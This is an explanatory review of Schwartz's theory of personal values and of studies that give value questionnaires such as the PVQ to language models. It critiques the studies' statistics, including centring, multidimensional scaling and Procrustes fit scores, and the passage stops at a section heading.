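# Do prompted language models show human-like value structures on psychological questionnaires?

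## What do value questionnaires measure in people?

Personal values are broad goals that people consider important in their lives, such as security, independence or the welfare of others. Psychologists measure them with questionnaires. In samples from many countries, people who care a great deal about one value tend to care about certain others too, and to give less weight to values that conflict with it. On a map that places compatible values close together and conflicting values far apart, the values form a rough circle. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often after telling the model to answer as a person who holds a particular value. They want to know whether the circle also appears in the models' answers, and what it would mean if it did.

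Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, gave six models a questionnaire of 57 short portraits of people. One portrait in the women's version reads: "It is important to her to take care of people she is close to." The respondent rates how much the woman in the portrait is like her, choosing from "not like me at all" (1), "not like me" (2), "a little like me" (3), "moderately like me" (4), "like me" (5) and "very much like me" (6). Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) explain that four of the six answers express some likeness because people tend to think it socially desirable to find values important, so finer distinctions are most useful among those answers.

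A language model is trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next small piece, and it writes one piece at a time. Most models are then instruction-tuned, which means they are trained further on requests paired with suitable replies so that they answer a question instead of continuing it. The user's text is called the prompt. For each next piece, the model computes a probability for every candidate, and a setting called temperature controls the choice among them. At 0 the program takes the most probable piece, so repeated runs are nearly identical. Runs differ at 0.7 because the program sometimes picks less probable pieces. Rozen and colleagues ran their prompts at both settings. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) ran each prompt 100 times at 0.7 on seven instruction-tuned models. They needed many runs because the circle is a pattern across many respondents,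 and each run has to stand in for one person.

### Schwartz's theory

Both teams took their theory and questionnaires from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Researchers who test the values of language models use his framework more than any other, according to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025).

A value, in Schwartz's sense, is a desirable goal that applies across situations and serves as a guiding principle in someone's life. Achievement is a value, but wanting to win a particular match is too specific to be one. Attitudes and norms also differ from values because they usually concern specific actions or objects. A person's values are ordered by importance. Almost any act serves some values at the expense of others, so the relative importance of a person's values guides what they do.

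Schwartz derived his list of values from three things that human life requires: meeting the biological needs of individuals, coordinating with other people, and keeping groups alive. Conformity, for example, comes from the need to restrain impulses that would hurt others and disrupt the group. The 1992 theory had ten values. To check for gaps, researchers in 18 countries added items for values they thought the list had missed. *Basic Human Values* reports that the new items correlated with the existing values as expected and did not reveal an eleventh.

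The table lists the ten values in their order around the circle, so the last value is next to the first. The right-hand column shows the nineteen narrower values of the 2012 version.

| Higher-order value | Value in 1992 | Goal | Values in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
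| On the border | Hedonism | Pleasure | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, control of people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| On the border | (none) | Protecting one's public image | Face |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Keeping up custom or religion | Tradition |
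| Conservation | Conformity | Not breaking rules or upsetting people | Rules; interpersonal |
| On the border | (none) | Accepting one's own insignificance | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Dependability; caring |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

Schwartz had always treated his circle of values as a continuum that can be divided as finely as a purpose requires. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided it into nineteen values instead of ten, and argued that narrower values predict more. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about the security of society were more likely to expect harm from immigration, but caring about personal security did not predict that expectation, a difference that a single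 security score would have hidden. In data from 6,059 people in ten countries, the nineteen values could be distinguished from one another, and their order around the circle largely matched the prediction.

The theory is based on conflicts between opposite values. Pursuing personal success often means passing over chances to help others, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Seeking novelty undermines the customs that someone who values tradition would keep. But the same action can serve neighbouring values. Personal success, for example, tends to raise a person's social position, so pursuing it serves both achievement and power.

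This is a claim about acts, and the step from acts to questionnaire answers needs an argument of its own. People can and do pursue competing values, Schwartz (2022) writes, only not in a single act; they do so at different times and in different settings. Nothing in the theory, then, stops one person from rating both achievement and benevolence highly. Rozen and colleagues describe a process that would make such people less common. Holding competing values brings stress and indecision when a dilemma comes up, and over the years people's values shift towards a more coherent set. The prediction for questionnaires is therefore statistical: across many people, ratings of opposite values should go together less than ratings of neighbours. (The meaning of the items could supply part of this pattern by itself, since a sentence about obeying rules resembles one about keeping customs before anyone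 has answered either.)

### The questionnaires and their scores

Schwartz's first instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, had people rate abstract terms such as "equality" or "wealth" as guiding principles. It worked less well with adolescents and with people who had little schooling. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ, he replaced the terms with portraits of people and did not use the word "value". Respondents judge how similar the person in the portrait is to them, not how similar they are to that person. Schwartz and Cieciuch reason that the reverse comparison would make respondents think about their whole self-image, much of which has nothing to do with values.

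In the work on models, Yehudai and colleagues used the PVQ-40, which has 40 items for the ten values, and Rozen and colleagues used the PVQ-RR, which has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen values. PVQ-40 portraits are two sentences long. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* used a short German version with the same format, in which a self-direction item begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him" and adds that he likes doing things in his own way. A respondent might accept one half and reject the other, so the PVQ-RR uses a single sentence for each portrait.

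The newer version, the PVQ-RR, is also the better instrument. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares the two using Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to the items for one value vary together across respondents and has a maximum of 1. The average for the ten values is 0.64 on the PVQ-40 and 0.77 on the PVQ-RR. The gap is wider on a second test, which checks whether each value occupies its own region on a map of a sample's answers. All ten values were separate in 44% of 97 samples with the PVQ-40 and in 80% of 90 samples with the PVQ-RR. In 65% of the PVQ-RR samples, all nineteen values were separate. Most of these samples had only 150 to 300 people, which makes separation harder. Still, a model that failed to separate two neighbouring values on the PVQ-40 would do no worse than most human samples.

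To score the questionnaire, the researcher averages a respondent's ratings on the items for each value. Because some people give high ratings to everything, the researcher then usually subtracts the respondent's average over the whole questionnaire, a step called centring. Suppose someone answers 6, 5 and 6 to the three benevolence-caring items and averages 4.2 overall. Her raw score is 5.67 and her centred score is 1.47. The centred score measures how important the value is to her compared with her other values, and the theory is about this relative importance.

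### A shared ranking and a circle

One regularity in human answers is that, on average, people in most societies put benevolence near the top and power at the bottom, even though individuals differ widely. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) calls this combination surprising in view of findings from 82 countries. Across the 49 cultural groups studied by Schwartz and Cieciuch, the median score for benevolence-caring was 0.79 points above people's own average rating, and the median for power-dominance was 1.40 points below it. Both kinds of self-direction also ranked high, and tradition ranked just above the two power values. The differences between groups were modest by comparison, with a quarter of groups scoring below 0.56 on benevolence-caring and a quarter scoring above −1.11 on power-dominance. The order of values within each group is more reliable, but Schwartz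 and Cieciuch warn against comparing averages between countries, because the scales were not equivalent enough and most groups were convenience samples.

The other regularity, the circle, concerns differences between people. Neither the circle nor the ranking implies the other. If 300 respondents all give the same answers, with benevolence first and power last, their ranking matches the human one perfectly, but their values have no correlations because the answers don't vary from person to person. A society that puts power first and benevolence last could still show the circle, provided that members who rate power higher than their neighbours do also rate benevolence lower. Language models can produce identical respondents at temperature 0, so Rozen and colleagues checked the ranking and the correlations separately.

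The largest body of evidence for the circle of nineteen values comes from Schwartz and Cieciuch, who assembled PVQ-RR answers from 53,472 people in 32 language versions. They pooled the correlations, weighting every group equally, and mapped the values with multidimensional scaling, which places highly correlated items close together. The order of the values around the circle matched the theory exactly.

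The maps of individual groups deviate further. Schwartz and Cieciuch compared each group's map with the pooled map on its two dimensions, using a similarity coefficient for which 0.90 is a common threshold. All 49 groups met this threshold on one dimension, and 40 met it on the other. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines scored below 0.85 on that second dimension, which indicates a clear mismatch. The test is somewhat lenient because the pooled map was built from the same 49 groups.

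The questionnaire measures some values more reliably than others. Fifteen of the nineteen values reached an alpha of 0.60, a lenient standard suited to three-item scales, in at least 41 of the groups. Achievement reached it in 27, personal security in 16 and humility in only 4. The four higher-order values, which draw on many more items, met a stricter standard of 0.70 in every group. Results about openness versus conservation therefore rest on much more reliable measurement than results about the exact position of humility.

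*The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) mostly replicated the theory's structure, using a Chinese PVQ-RR given to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60. The four higher-order values lay opposite one another as the theory requires, but some narrower values were not where the theory places them. Benevolence-dependability, the wish to be reliable and trustworthy, lay between self-enhancement and conservation, across the map from benevolence-caring. Both security values lay close to universalism. The ranking also differed from the usual one, with societal security first and benevolence-caring second, but the two power values still came last. Wang and colleagues explain these differences by Confucian ideas of trust and a collectivist understanding of safety. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. More than half of the participants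 whose age and sex are known were under 18. Among those aged 51 to 60, the map hardly resembled the overall one, but that group had only 91 members.

### The circle within one person

All of this evidence compares people with one another, but Schwartz's explanation is about what happens within a person who has to choose between values. Correlations across people can form a circle even if individual people's value profiles don't follow its order.

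Psychologists have tested the structure of individuals' values with a method called unfolding, which places people and values on the same map. Each person's point should lie close to the values they rate highly and far from those they rate low. The method does not assume that the values form a circle. In five samples, including a representative one from Britain, a general one from the United States and students in Britain and Iran, the values formed clear circles, largely in the predicted order, and the map represented most individuals well. The analysis used three value questionnaires, so the finding does not depend on the wording of any one of them.

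Most individuals' ratings fit the circle, which is good support for the theory, although some people's fit it poorly. If a human-like value structure includes coherence within each respondent, a set of model runs should show the right correlations overall, and the answers within each run should also fit together as one person's would.

### How far the circle varies

In some human populations, the ten values do not form a good circle. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, gathered 318 tables of correlations among the values, covering 251,239 people in 65 countries. They sorted the tables into eight clusters with similar patterns and tested each cluster against a mathematical definition of a circle, in which correlations with any given value must fall on the way to the opposite side and rise again on the way back.

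Three clusters, containing nearly half of the people, fitted the predicted circular order well, but two others, containing more than a third, clearly did not. In those two, the openness and self-enhancement values grouped together on one side and the conservation and self-transcendence values on the other, which is closer to a line than a circle. Culture alone does not explain the split, since Eastern European samples made up most of one of these two clusters but also a good part of a cluster that came close to the predicted order.

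Steinmetz and colleagues raise two further problems. Multidimensional scaling has a known bias towards showing circles, so a round map is weaker evidence than it looks. Response habits, such as agreeing with every item, also raise all correlations. In one small cluster, where most studies had used the older survey of abstract terms, even the lowest estimated correlation between opposite values was 0.62. In the three clusters that fitted well, the lowest correlation ranged from −0.20 to 0.04, so opposite values were close to unrelated and seldom strongly opposed.

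Strack and Dobewall (2012) measured the flattening in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, using 98 samples from the European Social Survey, which is repeated every two years and includes a 21-item PVQ. They analyzed the circle along its two diagonals. One runs from values that express growth, such as self-direction and universalism, to values that protect against threat, such as security and conformity. The other runs from values with a personal focus to those with a social focus. For each sample, they estimated how much of the variation in answers lay along each diagonal and how much reflected a tendency to agree with everything.

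The growth–protection axis accounted for 22% of the variation in Austria in 2002 and 2% in Turkey in 2008. It stayed below 5% in nine samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine. The axis accounted for more of the variation in countries with higher economic and social development (a correlation of 0.76) and less where the share of plain agreement was larger (−0.71). Strack and Dobewall conclude that the circle is an ellipse, or even a line, in less developed countries.

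The later PVQ-RR data only partly support those findings. Four of those five countries appear among Schwartz and Cieciuch's groups. Romania, Slovakia and Ukraine matched the pooled circle on both dimensions, while Turkey missed the threshold on one. But each of these four samples had fewer than 350 people and an average age under 25, so they represent their countries poorly. Schwartz and Cieciuch also mapped centred scores, and Strack and Dobewall object that centring itself produces some negative correlation between opposing values. Longer questionnaires, younger respondents and different calculations could each explain part of the disagreement, and nobody has varied them one at a time on the same population.

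Rozen and colleagues compare models with Schwartz and Cieciuch's data from all 49 groups, and Yehudai and colleagues compare them with correlations collected from a range of human studies. In both cases, the human standard is an average over populations, some of which would not match it themselves. A model's mismatch score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the same score would be for Ghana or the Philippines.

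## How is the pattern among values calculated and compared?

The calculation turns a table of ratings into one number that measures how closely a model's map of values resembles a human map. This number is easy to misread because some of the steps discard information, and one of them creates negative correlations by itself.

### From ratings to correlations

The value scores form a table with one row for each respondent, or each run of a model, and one column for each value. The researcher may then centre each row, and next computes Pearson's correlation for every pair of columns:

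r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are one respondent's scores on two values, x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two columns, and the sums run over all respondents. The correlation is positive if people who score above average on one value also tend to score above average on the other, and negative if they tend to score below average on the other. Ten values form 45 pairs and nineteen form 171. The correlations for all pairs form a square table called the correlation matrix.

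An invented example with four respondents and two values shows how much centring can matter.

| Respondent | Average of all 40 ratings | Benevolence | Power | Benevolence, centred | Power, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.75 | 6 | 4 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| B | 4.75 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 3.25 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| D | 3.25 | 3 | 3 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Benevolence and power correlate at 0.6 in the raw scores and at −0.6 in the centred scores. The raw correlation is positive because A and B rated everything higher than C and D did. Centring removes that difference, and the remaining pattern is that A and C rate benevolence well above power, while B and D rate the two alike.

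### What centring does to the correlations

Centring makes each respondent's value scores add up to zero, provided that every value has the same number of items, as in the PVQ-RR. A respondent who scores high on one value must then score lower on the others taken together. This pushes the correlations down by an amount that simple algebra gives. If k values all have the same variance σ² and their average correlation is r̄, the variance of their sum is

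kσ² + k(k − 1)r̄σ²

The sum is zero for everyone, so its variance is also zero, which gives r̄ = −1/(k − 1). r̄ is therefore −0.33 for four values, −0.11 for ten and −0.06 for nineteen.

Random answers would produce the same average correlations, so a slightly negative correlation between two centred values is no evidence that they conflict. The evidence for a circle is that neighbouring values correlate above the average and opposite values well below it. If all values have equal variances and all raw correlations are equal, centring doesn't create these differences.

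Some instruments are designed to prevent differences in rating level. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) gives people and models a Q-sort, in which they rank statements against one another. The number of places at each rank is fixed and the same for every respondent, so no respondent can rate everything highly. But every respondent then has the same total, which still pushes the correlations downward.

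Psychologists disagree about whether to centre scores at all. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, compared raw and centred scores in six samples, the largest with 54,673 adults from 29 European countries. Between 76% and 100% of the raw correlations among the ten values were positive. Researchers usually attribute this to a habit of agreeing with items. Borg and Bardi think the average rating may also measure how far values in general guide people. In the large European sample, people with higher average ratings were somewhat more likely to report a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22) and to feel positive about themselves (0.24). These answers all came from one survey, however, so a habit of agreeing could also account for some of the correlation.

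Using raw or centred data made little difference to the map in these samples. Borg and Bardi measured misfit with Stress, which is lower when distances on the map reproduce the correlations better. Centred data fit a perfect circle better, with lower Stress in all six samples, but raw data had slightly lower Stress in all six when the values were not forced onto a circle.

Borg, Hermann and colleagues (2019), in *Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values support Schwartz's …*, found that raw and centred scores gave nearly identical maps for another value questionnaire, completed by 3,272 residents of Mannheim. They also cite advice from the European Social Survey to use raw scores for mapping, because centring makes each score an exact function of the others. Borg and Bardi leave the general question open.

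Rozen and colleagues describe centring when they rank the values but do not mention it for the correlations. Yehudai and colleagues define their correlation matrix without a centring step. If they used raw scores, a prompt that makes a model agree with everything would raise all the correlations in their data. In people, raw and centred scores give closely matching maps, which is somewhat reassuring, but the correlations in those data were mostly positive, and those from model runs under very different prompts may not be.

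### Where the variation comes from

The formula for r divides by the spread of each column, so correlations can't be computed when respondents are identical. Rozen and colleagues could not compute a map for Google's Gemma 2 27B because it gave constant scores on some values at temperature 0 when it had only the questionnaire instructions.

In human samples, scores on each value vary because people differ. With a single model, the variation must come from another source, and what a correlation between values means depends on that source.

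One source of variation is sampling noise. The researcher repeats the same prompt at a temperature above 0 and correlates the small departures from the model's usual answers. Power and achievement, for example, correlate positively if runs that rate power higher than usual also tend to rate achievement higher. This may well happen when a model answers the whole questionnaire in one reply, because each answer is conditioned on the earlier ones. But the spread is often small, and a few odd runs can determine the correlation. At temperature 0, Rozen and colleagues still obtained maps for the other five models under the same bare instructions. Repeated runs should be nearly identical at that setting, so the variation probably came from male and female versions of the questionnaire or from tiny numerical differences between runs. Such a map reflects little about how respondents in a population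 differ.

Changing the prompt creates much larger differences. Suppose a researcher tells the model to answer as someone who values power in half of the runs, and as someone who values benevolence in the other half. The first half average 5 on power and 3 on benevolence, and the second half average 2 on power and 5 on benevolence. Within each half, the two scores are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.5. Across all runs, power and benevolence correlate at −0.85, entirely because the two instructions differ. If 90% of the runs received the power instruction, the correlation would be −0.67, even though the model's behaviour under each instruction had not changed.

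Correlations of this kind show how a model adjusts its other answers when a prompt changes one value. They also depend on the mixture of prompts the researcher chooses. Yehudai and colleagues tried five mixtures, including one with an equal share for each of ten value prompts and one with shares based on how common each dominant value is among people.

Researchers can also get variation by testing different models. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) measured language models on five value factors of its own and found a circular pattern in the correlations among the factors. A correlation across models would show whether models that score high on one value also score high on another, but not how the values fit together in any one model. Such a correlation could reflect the habits of the companies that trained the models. Models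 from the same company also share data and methods, so they are not independent respondents.

One model under many prompts is arguably closer to one person in many conversations than to many different people. *Value Faces* (2026) provides human data of this kind. It correlated the values that people expressed across separate conversations, after normalising the ratings within each participant. The average correlation fell from 0.26 for adjacent values to −0.17 for opposite ones. Rozen and colleagues and Yehudai and colleagues instead use between-person correlations as their human standard.

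### From correlations to a map

Multidimensional scaling needs distances, so the researcher has to turn high correlations into short distances. A common formula is

d = √(2(1 − r))

Researchers can convert the correlation between two values into a distance. They rescale each value's column of scores to have an average of 0 and a length of 1, then measure the straight-line distance between the two columns. A correlation of 1 becomes a distance of 0, and 0.5 becomes 1. A correlation of 0 becomes 1.41, −0.5 becomes 1.73, and −1 becomes 2.

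The MDS program places one point per value on a plane and measures the mismatch between the distances m on the map and the distances d from the data, usually as

Stress = √(Σ(d − m)² / Σm²)

It then shifts the points repeatedly until the mismatch stops falling. Metric MDS fits the distances themselves. Ordinal MDS, the usual kind in value research, fits only their order, so any conversion that turns higher correlations into shorter distances gives the same result. Neither Rozen and colleagues nor Yehudai and colleagues state in their method sections which kind of MDS or which conversion they used.

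If four values form a circle in which neighbours correlate at 0 and opposites at −1, the distances between them are 1.41 and 2. These are the side and diagonal of a square, so the Stress is zero. If the correlations are instead −0.2 for neighbours and −0.6 for opposites, the pattern is much weaker. The distances become 1.55 and 1.79, and no flat figure has those proportions. The best-fitting square has sides of 1.41 and diagonals of 1.99, so the map looks nearly the same as before. Only the higher Stress shows that the circular pattern is weaker in the data than it appears on the map. Rozen and colleagues and Yehudai and colleagues do not report Stress for their maps.

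Schwartz's circle can appear on the map without negative correlations, because opposite values only have to correlate less than neighbouring ones do. In the same example, Borg and Bardi obtained the circle from raw scores that were nearly all positively correlated. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) nevertheless treats negative correlations as essential to the circle. Conflict between opposite values is central to Schwartz's theory, but the map alone doesn't show whether a model treats two values as conflicting. That requires checking the correlation between them.

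### Fitting one map to another

An MDS map has no natural orientation or size, so two maps of the same pattern can look quite different. A Procrustes comparison removes these meaningless differences before it measures the mismatch. In SciPy, a library of scientific software, the function for this works as follows:

1. It moves both maps so that their centres coincide.
2. It rescales each map so that the squared distances of its points from the centre add up to 1.
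3. It rotates the second map, reflects it if that helps, and rescales it again to bring matching points as close together as possible.
4. It adds up the squared distances between matching points.

The result is the disparity, D, which is 0 for a perfect match and at most 1. *A Note on Procrustean Fittings of Noisy Configurations* (Borg and Mair, 2022) shows that a poorly matching map shrinks towards the centre during the third step, and that the shrinkage factor equals the correlation between the coordinates of the target and the fitted map. When both maps are at unit size, D = 1 − r², where r is this Procrustes correlation.

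When ten values are evenly spaced on a perfect circle, swapping two neighbours produces a disparity of 0.07 from the original arrangement, and swapping two opposite values produces 0.64. With nineteen values, swapping two neighbours produces only 0.01, and swapping two that are nine steps apart produces 0.37. Small errors of order therefore raise the disparity only slightly, especially with nineteen values.

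Disparity is also unaffected by the strength of the pattern, because rescaling makes a large circle and a small one identical. The two four-value examples above both give a square, so the disparity between them is 0, even though opposite values correlate at −1 in one and −0.6 in the other.

The target can also be a theoretical pattern instead of a human map. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares ten directions in a model's internal activity, one for each value, with the circle in Schwartz's theory. This ideal circle is free of the quirks of any human sample, but real human maps are not perfect circles, so a model could match people well and the ideal less well.

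### Reading the fit scores

Rozen and colleagues report a sum of squared differences, for which lower is better. They mention only rotating and shifting the maps, so it is unclear whether they also rescaled them, but their results suggest that they did. For runs with a value prompt, the sums range from 0.10 to 0.23. Substituting these for D in the formula r = √(1 − D) gives correlations of 0.95 and 0.88. They report correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 for the same prompt, so their sum is very probably the standard disparity.

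Yehudai and colleagues define their score as 1 − D, where higher is better, but in the caption of their results table they call the entries a "correlation with human data", and in an appendix they describe the similarity measure as a Pearson correlation between two correlation matrices. The explicit definition in the main text is the best guide. Under that definition, an entry of 80 means a disparity of 0.20 and a Procrustes correlation of 0.89. If 80 were itself a Procrustes correlation, the disparity would be 0.36. The entries therefore need converting before they can be compared with correlations from other papers.

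Comparing the matrices directly, as in that appendix, keeps information that a flat map loses. The researcher lists the correlations from both matrices in the same order and correlates the two lists. Including the diagonal, where every value correlates with itself at 1, inflates the result considerably. With the diagonal included, two unrelated matrices for ten values, with correlations that average −0.1 and have a standard deviation of 0.3, would correlate at about 0.57.

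Researchers can also correlate the distances on two maps, but this can hide large differences in shape. Three points at distances of 1, 2 and 3 lie on a straight line, and three points at distances of 11, 12 and 13 form a nearly equilateral triangle, yet the two sets of distances correlate perfectly. The congruence coefficient avoids this problem by multiplying matching distances without first subtracting their averages. But it can be high even for unrelated maps, which still scored about 0.81 in Borg and Mair's simulations.

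### What unrelated maps would score

Procrustes fitting always produces some resemblance, because it uses the best of all possible rotations and reflections. Borg and Mair fitted random maps to one another and found an average Procrustes correlation of 0.37 for 13 points (standard deviation 0.11) and 0.19 for 50 points. Squaring the correlations puts them on the scale of 1 − D, where they average about 0.15 for 13 points. This average is roughly inversely proportional to the number of points, so it can be estimated for the two questionnaires.

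| Measure | Perfect match | Unrelated maps, 10 values | Unrelated maps, 19 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity, D | 0 | about 0.8 | about 0.9 |
| 1 − D | 1 | about 0.2 | about 0.1 |
| Procrustes correlation | 1 | about 0.4 | about 0.3 |

A single random map can score well above the average for random maps. With 13 points, a map two standard deviations above that average would have a correlation of 0.59, or 0.34 on the scale of 1 − D.

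Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. In *Statistical Evaluation of Measures of Fit*, Langeheine (1982) simulated random maps with 5 to 30 points and recommended that researchers accept a match only if it fits better than 95% of the random ones. He applied this rule to a published study that compared six people's maps, each with 15 points in three dimensions, to a common target. The cut-off was a 1 − D of about 0.24, and only three of the six maps passed it under ordinary Procrustes fitting. Langeheine called this a rather weak test because it only rules out pure chance.

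Shuffling the value names gives each model its own baseline. The researcher keeps the points on the model's map in place, randomly reassigns the names to them, and repeats the comparison many times. A round map with its values in an arbitrary order would score no better than its shuffled copies.

Rozen and colleagues compare several prompts with one another but give no score for random or shuffled maps. This omission matters most for their weakest results. With the bare instructions, one model reached a disparity of about 0.9, which is what unrelated maps would get. The value prompts in both studies scored far better than chance, so a baseline would not overturn those results.

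Yehudai and colleagues drew 100 samples of 500 responses each, computed the fit for each sample and tested whether the average differed significantly from zero. But zero is the wrong reference point for 1 − D, because unrelated maps of ten values average about 0.2. The test also treats the 100 samples as independent evidence, although they all come from the same model runs, so drawing more samples would make the p-value smaller without adding any data.

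## What do models answer when they are told nothing about who they are?

A model needs a prompt to answer a questionnaire, and any prompt gives it some information it can use in its answers. The researcher has to explain the task, and often has to keep the model from giving the stock reply that a language model has no values. Several studies have still tested models without telling them which values to hold. Some compare the models' average value profiles with those of people, and others look for a structure in how the answers vary.

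### Profiles on Schwartz's questionnaire

An early comparison, *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (Elyoseph, 2024), tested Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in August 2023. Newer models have long since replaced all four. Each model completed the PVQ-RR ten times. The prompt told each model that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style, and asked how well each portrait matched that style. This question is not quite neutral, because a model could answer it from text about its maker's aims.

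For each model, Elyoseph averaged the centred scores over the runs and compared them with the median of the 49 groups in Schwartz and Cieciuch's data. All four models gave more weight to universalism than the median group did, and less to power, achievement and face. All except GPT-3.5 also gave more weight to self-direction and less to the security of society. The models differed on benevolence and conformity. People already put power last on this questionnaire, so the models' lower weight on power exaggerates a human tendency.

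The statistical test compared the average of ten runs with the human median. Repeated runs of one model vary little, so even a modest difference counts as significant. Many human groups also differ from the median, so it would have been more informative to check whether the models fell outside the range of the 49 groups.

Elyoseph then gave the models two dilemmas from mental health care, one between universalism and power, the other between self-direction and tradition. The models chose universalism and self-direction in all 80 runs. Elyoseph takes this as evidence that the profile predicts decisions. But GPT-3.5 chose self-direction as consistently as the others, although it had not rated that value above the human median. Since the choices never varied, they cannot show that a different profile would have led to a different decision.

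### A survey of 106 models

In a much larger study, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes to religion, politics, economic life and society. About 95,000 people had answered the same survey between 2017 and 2022.

Zhang and colleagues had each model answer 242 questions in 625 contexts, for a total of about 150,000 queries per model. The contexts cover every combination of four features of a situation (economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social rank), each at five levels. They describe a person in a situation without asking the model to hold a particular value. The results therefore show how a model answers on average across many circumstances, which only approximates its default profile.

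To compare models with people, the researchers converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. They then treated each model's answers, and each country's, as a cloud of points with an average and a spread, and measured the distance W between two clouds:

W² = |μₘ − μₕ|² + Tr(Σₘ + Σₕ − 2(Σₘ^½ Σₕ Σₘ^½)^½)

Here μₘ and μₕ are the average scores of the model and the human group, and Σₘ and Σₕ contain their variances and covariances. The first term measures the shift between the averages, and the second measures how much the clouds differ in size and shape. For a single value, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose a model averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a country averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. W² is then 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, and the shift accounts for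 90% of it.

The two most dissimilar countries in the survey were 0.484 apart. Most models were further than that from even their nearest country. The shift in the average accounted for 91.9% of the squared distance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a narrow, idealised set of values outside the range of human societies. They call this "value crystallization".

Comparing models with countries is a strict test. A country's average combines thousands of people whose differences largely cancel out, so countries vary less than individuals do, and many individuals would also fall outside the range of countries. But the models are far from the human average even by the standard of individuals. Closed-source models were on average 0.98 from the overall human average and open-source models 0.75, while the average distance between people was 0.53.

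The evidence that models form a tight cluster is weaker. It comes partly from a two-dimensional map made with UMAP, a method that keeps close neighbours together but does not preserve long distances, so a gap between models and people on the map may mean little. In the original ten dimensions, the distance from the human average ranges from 0.41 for Hunyuan-7B to 1.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the least varied country. These spreads also measure different things, because a model's spread comes from answering in 625 situations, while a country's comes from differences between people, who were not given those situations.

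### Do the scores measure Schwartz's values?

The World Values Survey questions were not written to measure Schwartz's ten values, so Zhang and colleagues had five language models label each question with the values it measures and kept the labels chosen by a majority. All five models assigned the question about how important friends are in the respondent's life to stimulation and conformity. Benevolence, the value about people close to oneself, did not win a majority. Someone who calls friends "very important" therefore gets a higher score for stimulation, the value about novelty and excitement.

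Language models learn from similar text, so the labelling models can all make the same mistake, as they seem to have done here. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless treat a unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence. The study also measured the values of four of the five labelling models, and of other models from the company that made the fifth.

The human scores are a better test of the labels. People usually rank power last on the PVQ-RR, but the average person in Zhang and colleagues' scores ranks it second, after universalism. Real differences between the samples could hardly explain this, so their "power" score probably measures something other than Schwartz's power.

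Stimulation is the highest value for nine of the twelve closed-source models listed in detail. Achievement is among the top three values for 11 of the 22 listed models, and benevolence for only 6. In contrast, all four of Elyoseph's models gave achievement less weight than people do. The 22 models are newer and answered different questions, but the labels alone could explain the disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the human respondents into five groups with similar profiles. Ten of the listed models are closest to the smallest group, which contains 10.5% of people and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. The researchers infer that the models resemble a minority with an extreme orientation towards power, but this contradicts their table, where none of those ten models has power among its three highest values. A model can be nearest to a group because they share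 other values, or because the remaining groups are further away.

A more basic problem is that the printed scoring formulas differ for people and models. For people, a value's score is the average of the answers to its questions, each converted to a number between 0 and 1. For models, the formula adds up the answers, counting some negatively. The reported distances are too small for a plain sum over so many questions, so the researchers must have rescaled it somewhere. But if they reversed some questions only for models, this alone would move every model's average away from the human average in much the same direction, and a large shift in the average is the study's main result. Comparing people's and models' answers to each question directly, without converting them into values, would show how much of the shift is real.

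Zhang and colleagues attribute the shift to the training that makes models safe and useful, but their own comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning give this explanation little support. Of 24 Qwen and Llama models compared this way, 11 moved closer to the centre of the human respondents after tuning and 13 moved further away. Some changes were large. Qwen3-4B's distance from the centre fell from 6.4 to 0.9, while Qwen3-0.6B's rose from 2.4 to 10.6. These distances are rough because they come from the UMAP map.

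Comparing a model with itself avoids the problem with the human scores, but not the problem with the labels. Social norms in the context affected scores on eight of the ten values, and social rank affected six. Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, while universalism and benevolence barely changed. A model's default profile therefore depends on the situation in the prompt. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering changed the average score on any value by at most 0.056. In two small models, a prompt instruction intended to change the values was enough to shift most of them by about as much as countries typically differ.

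### Looking for structure in repeated answers

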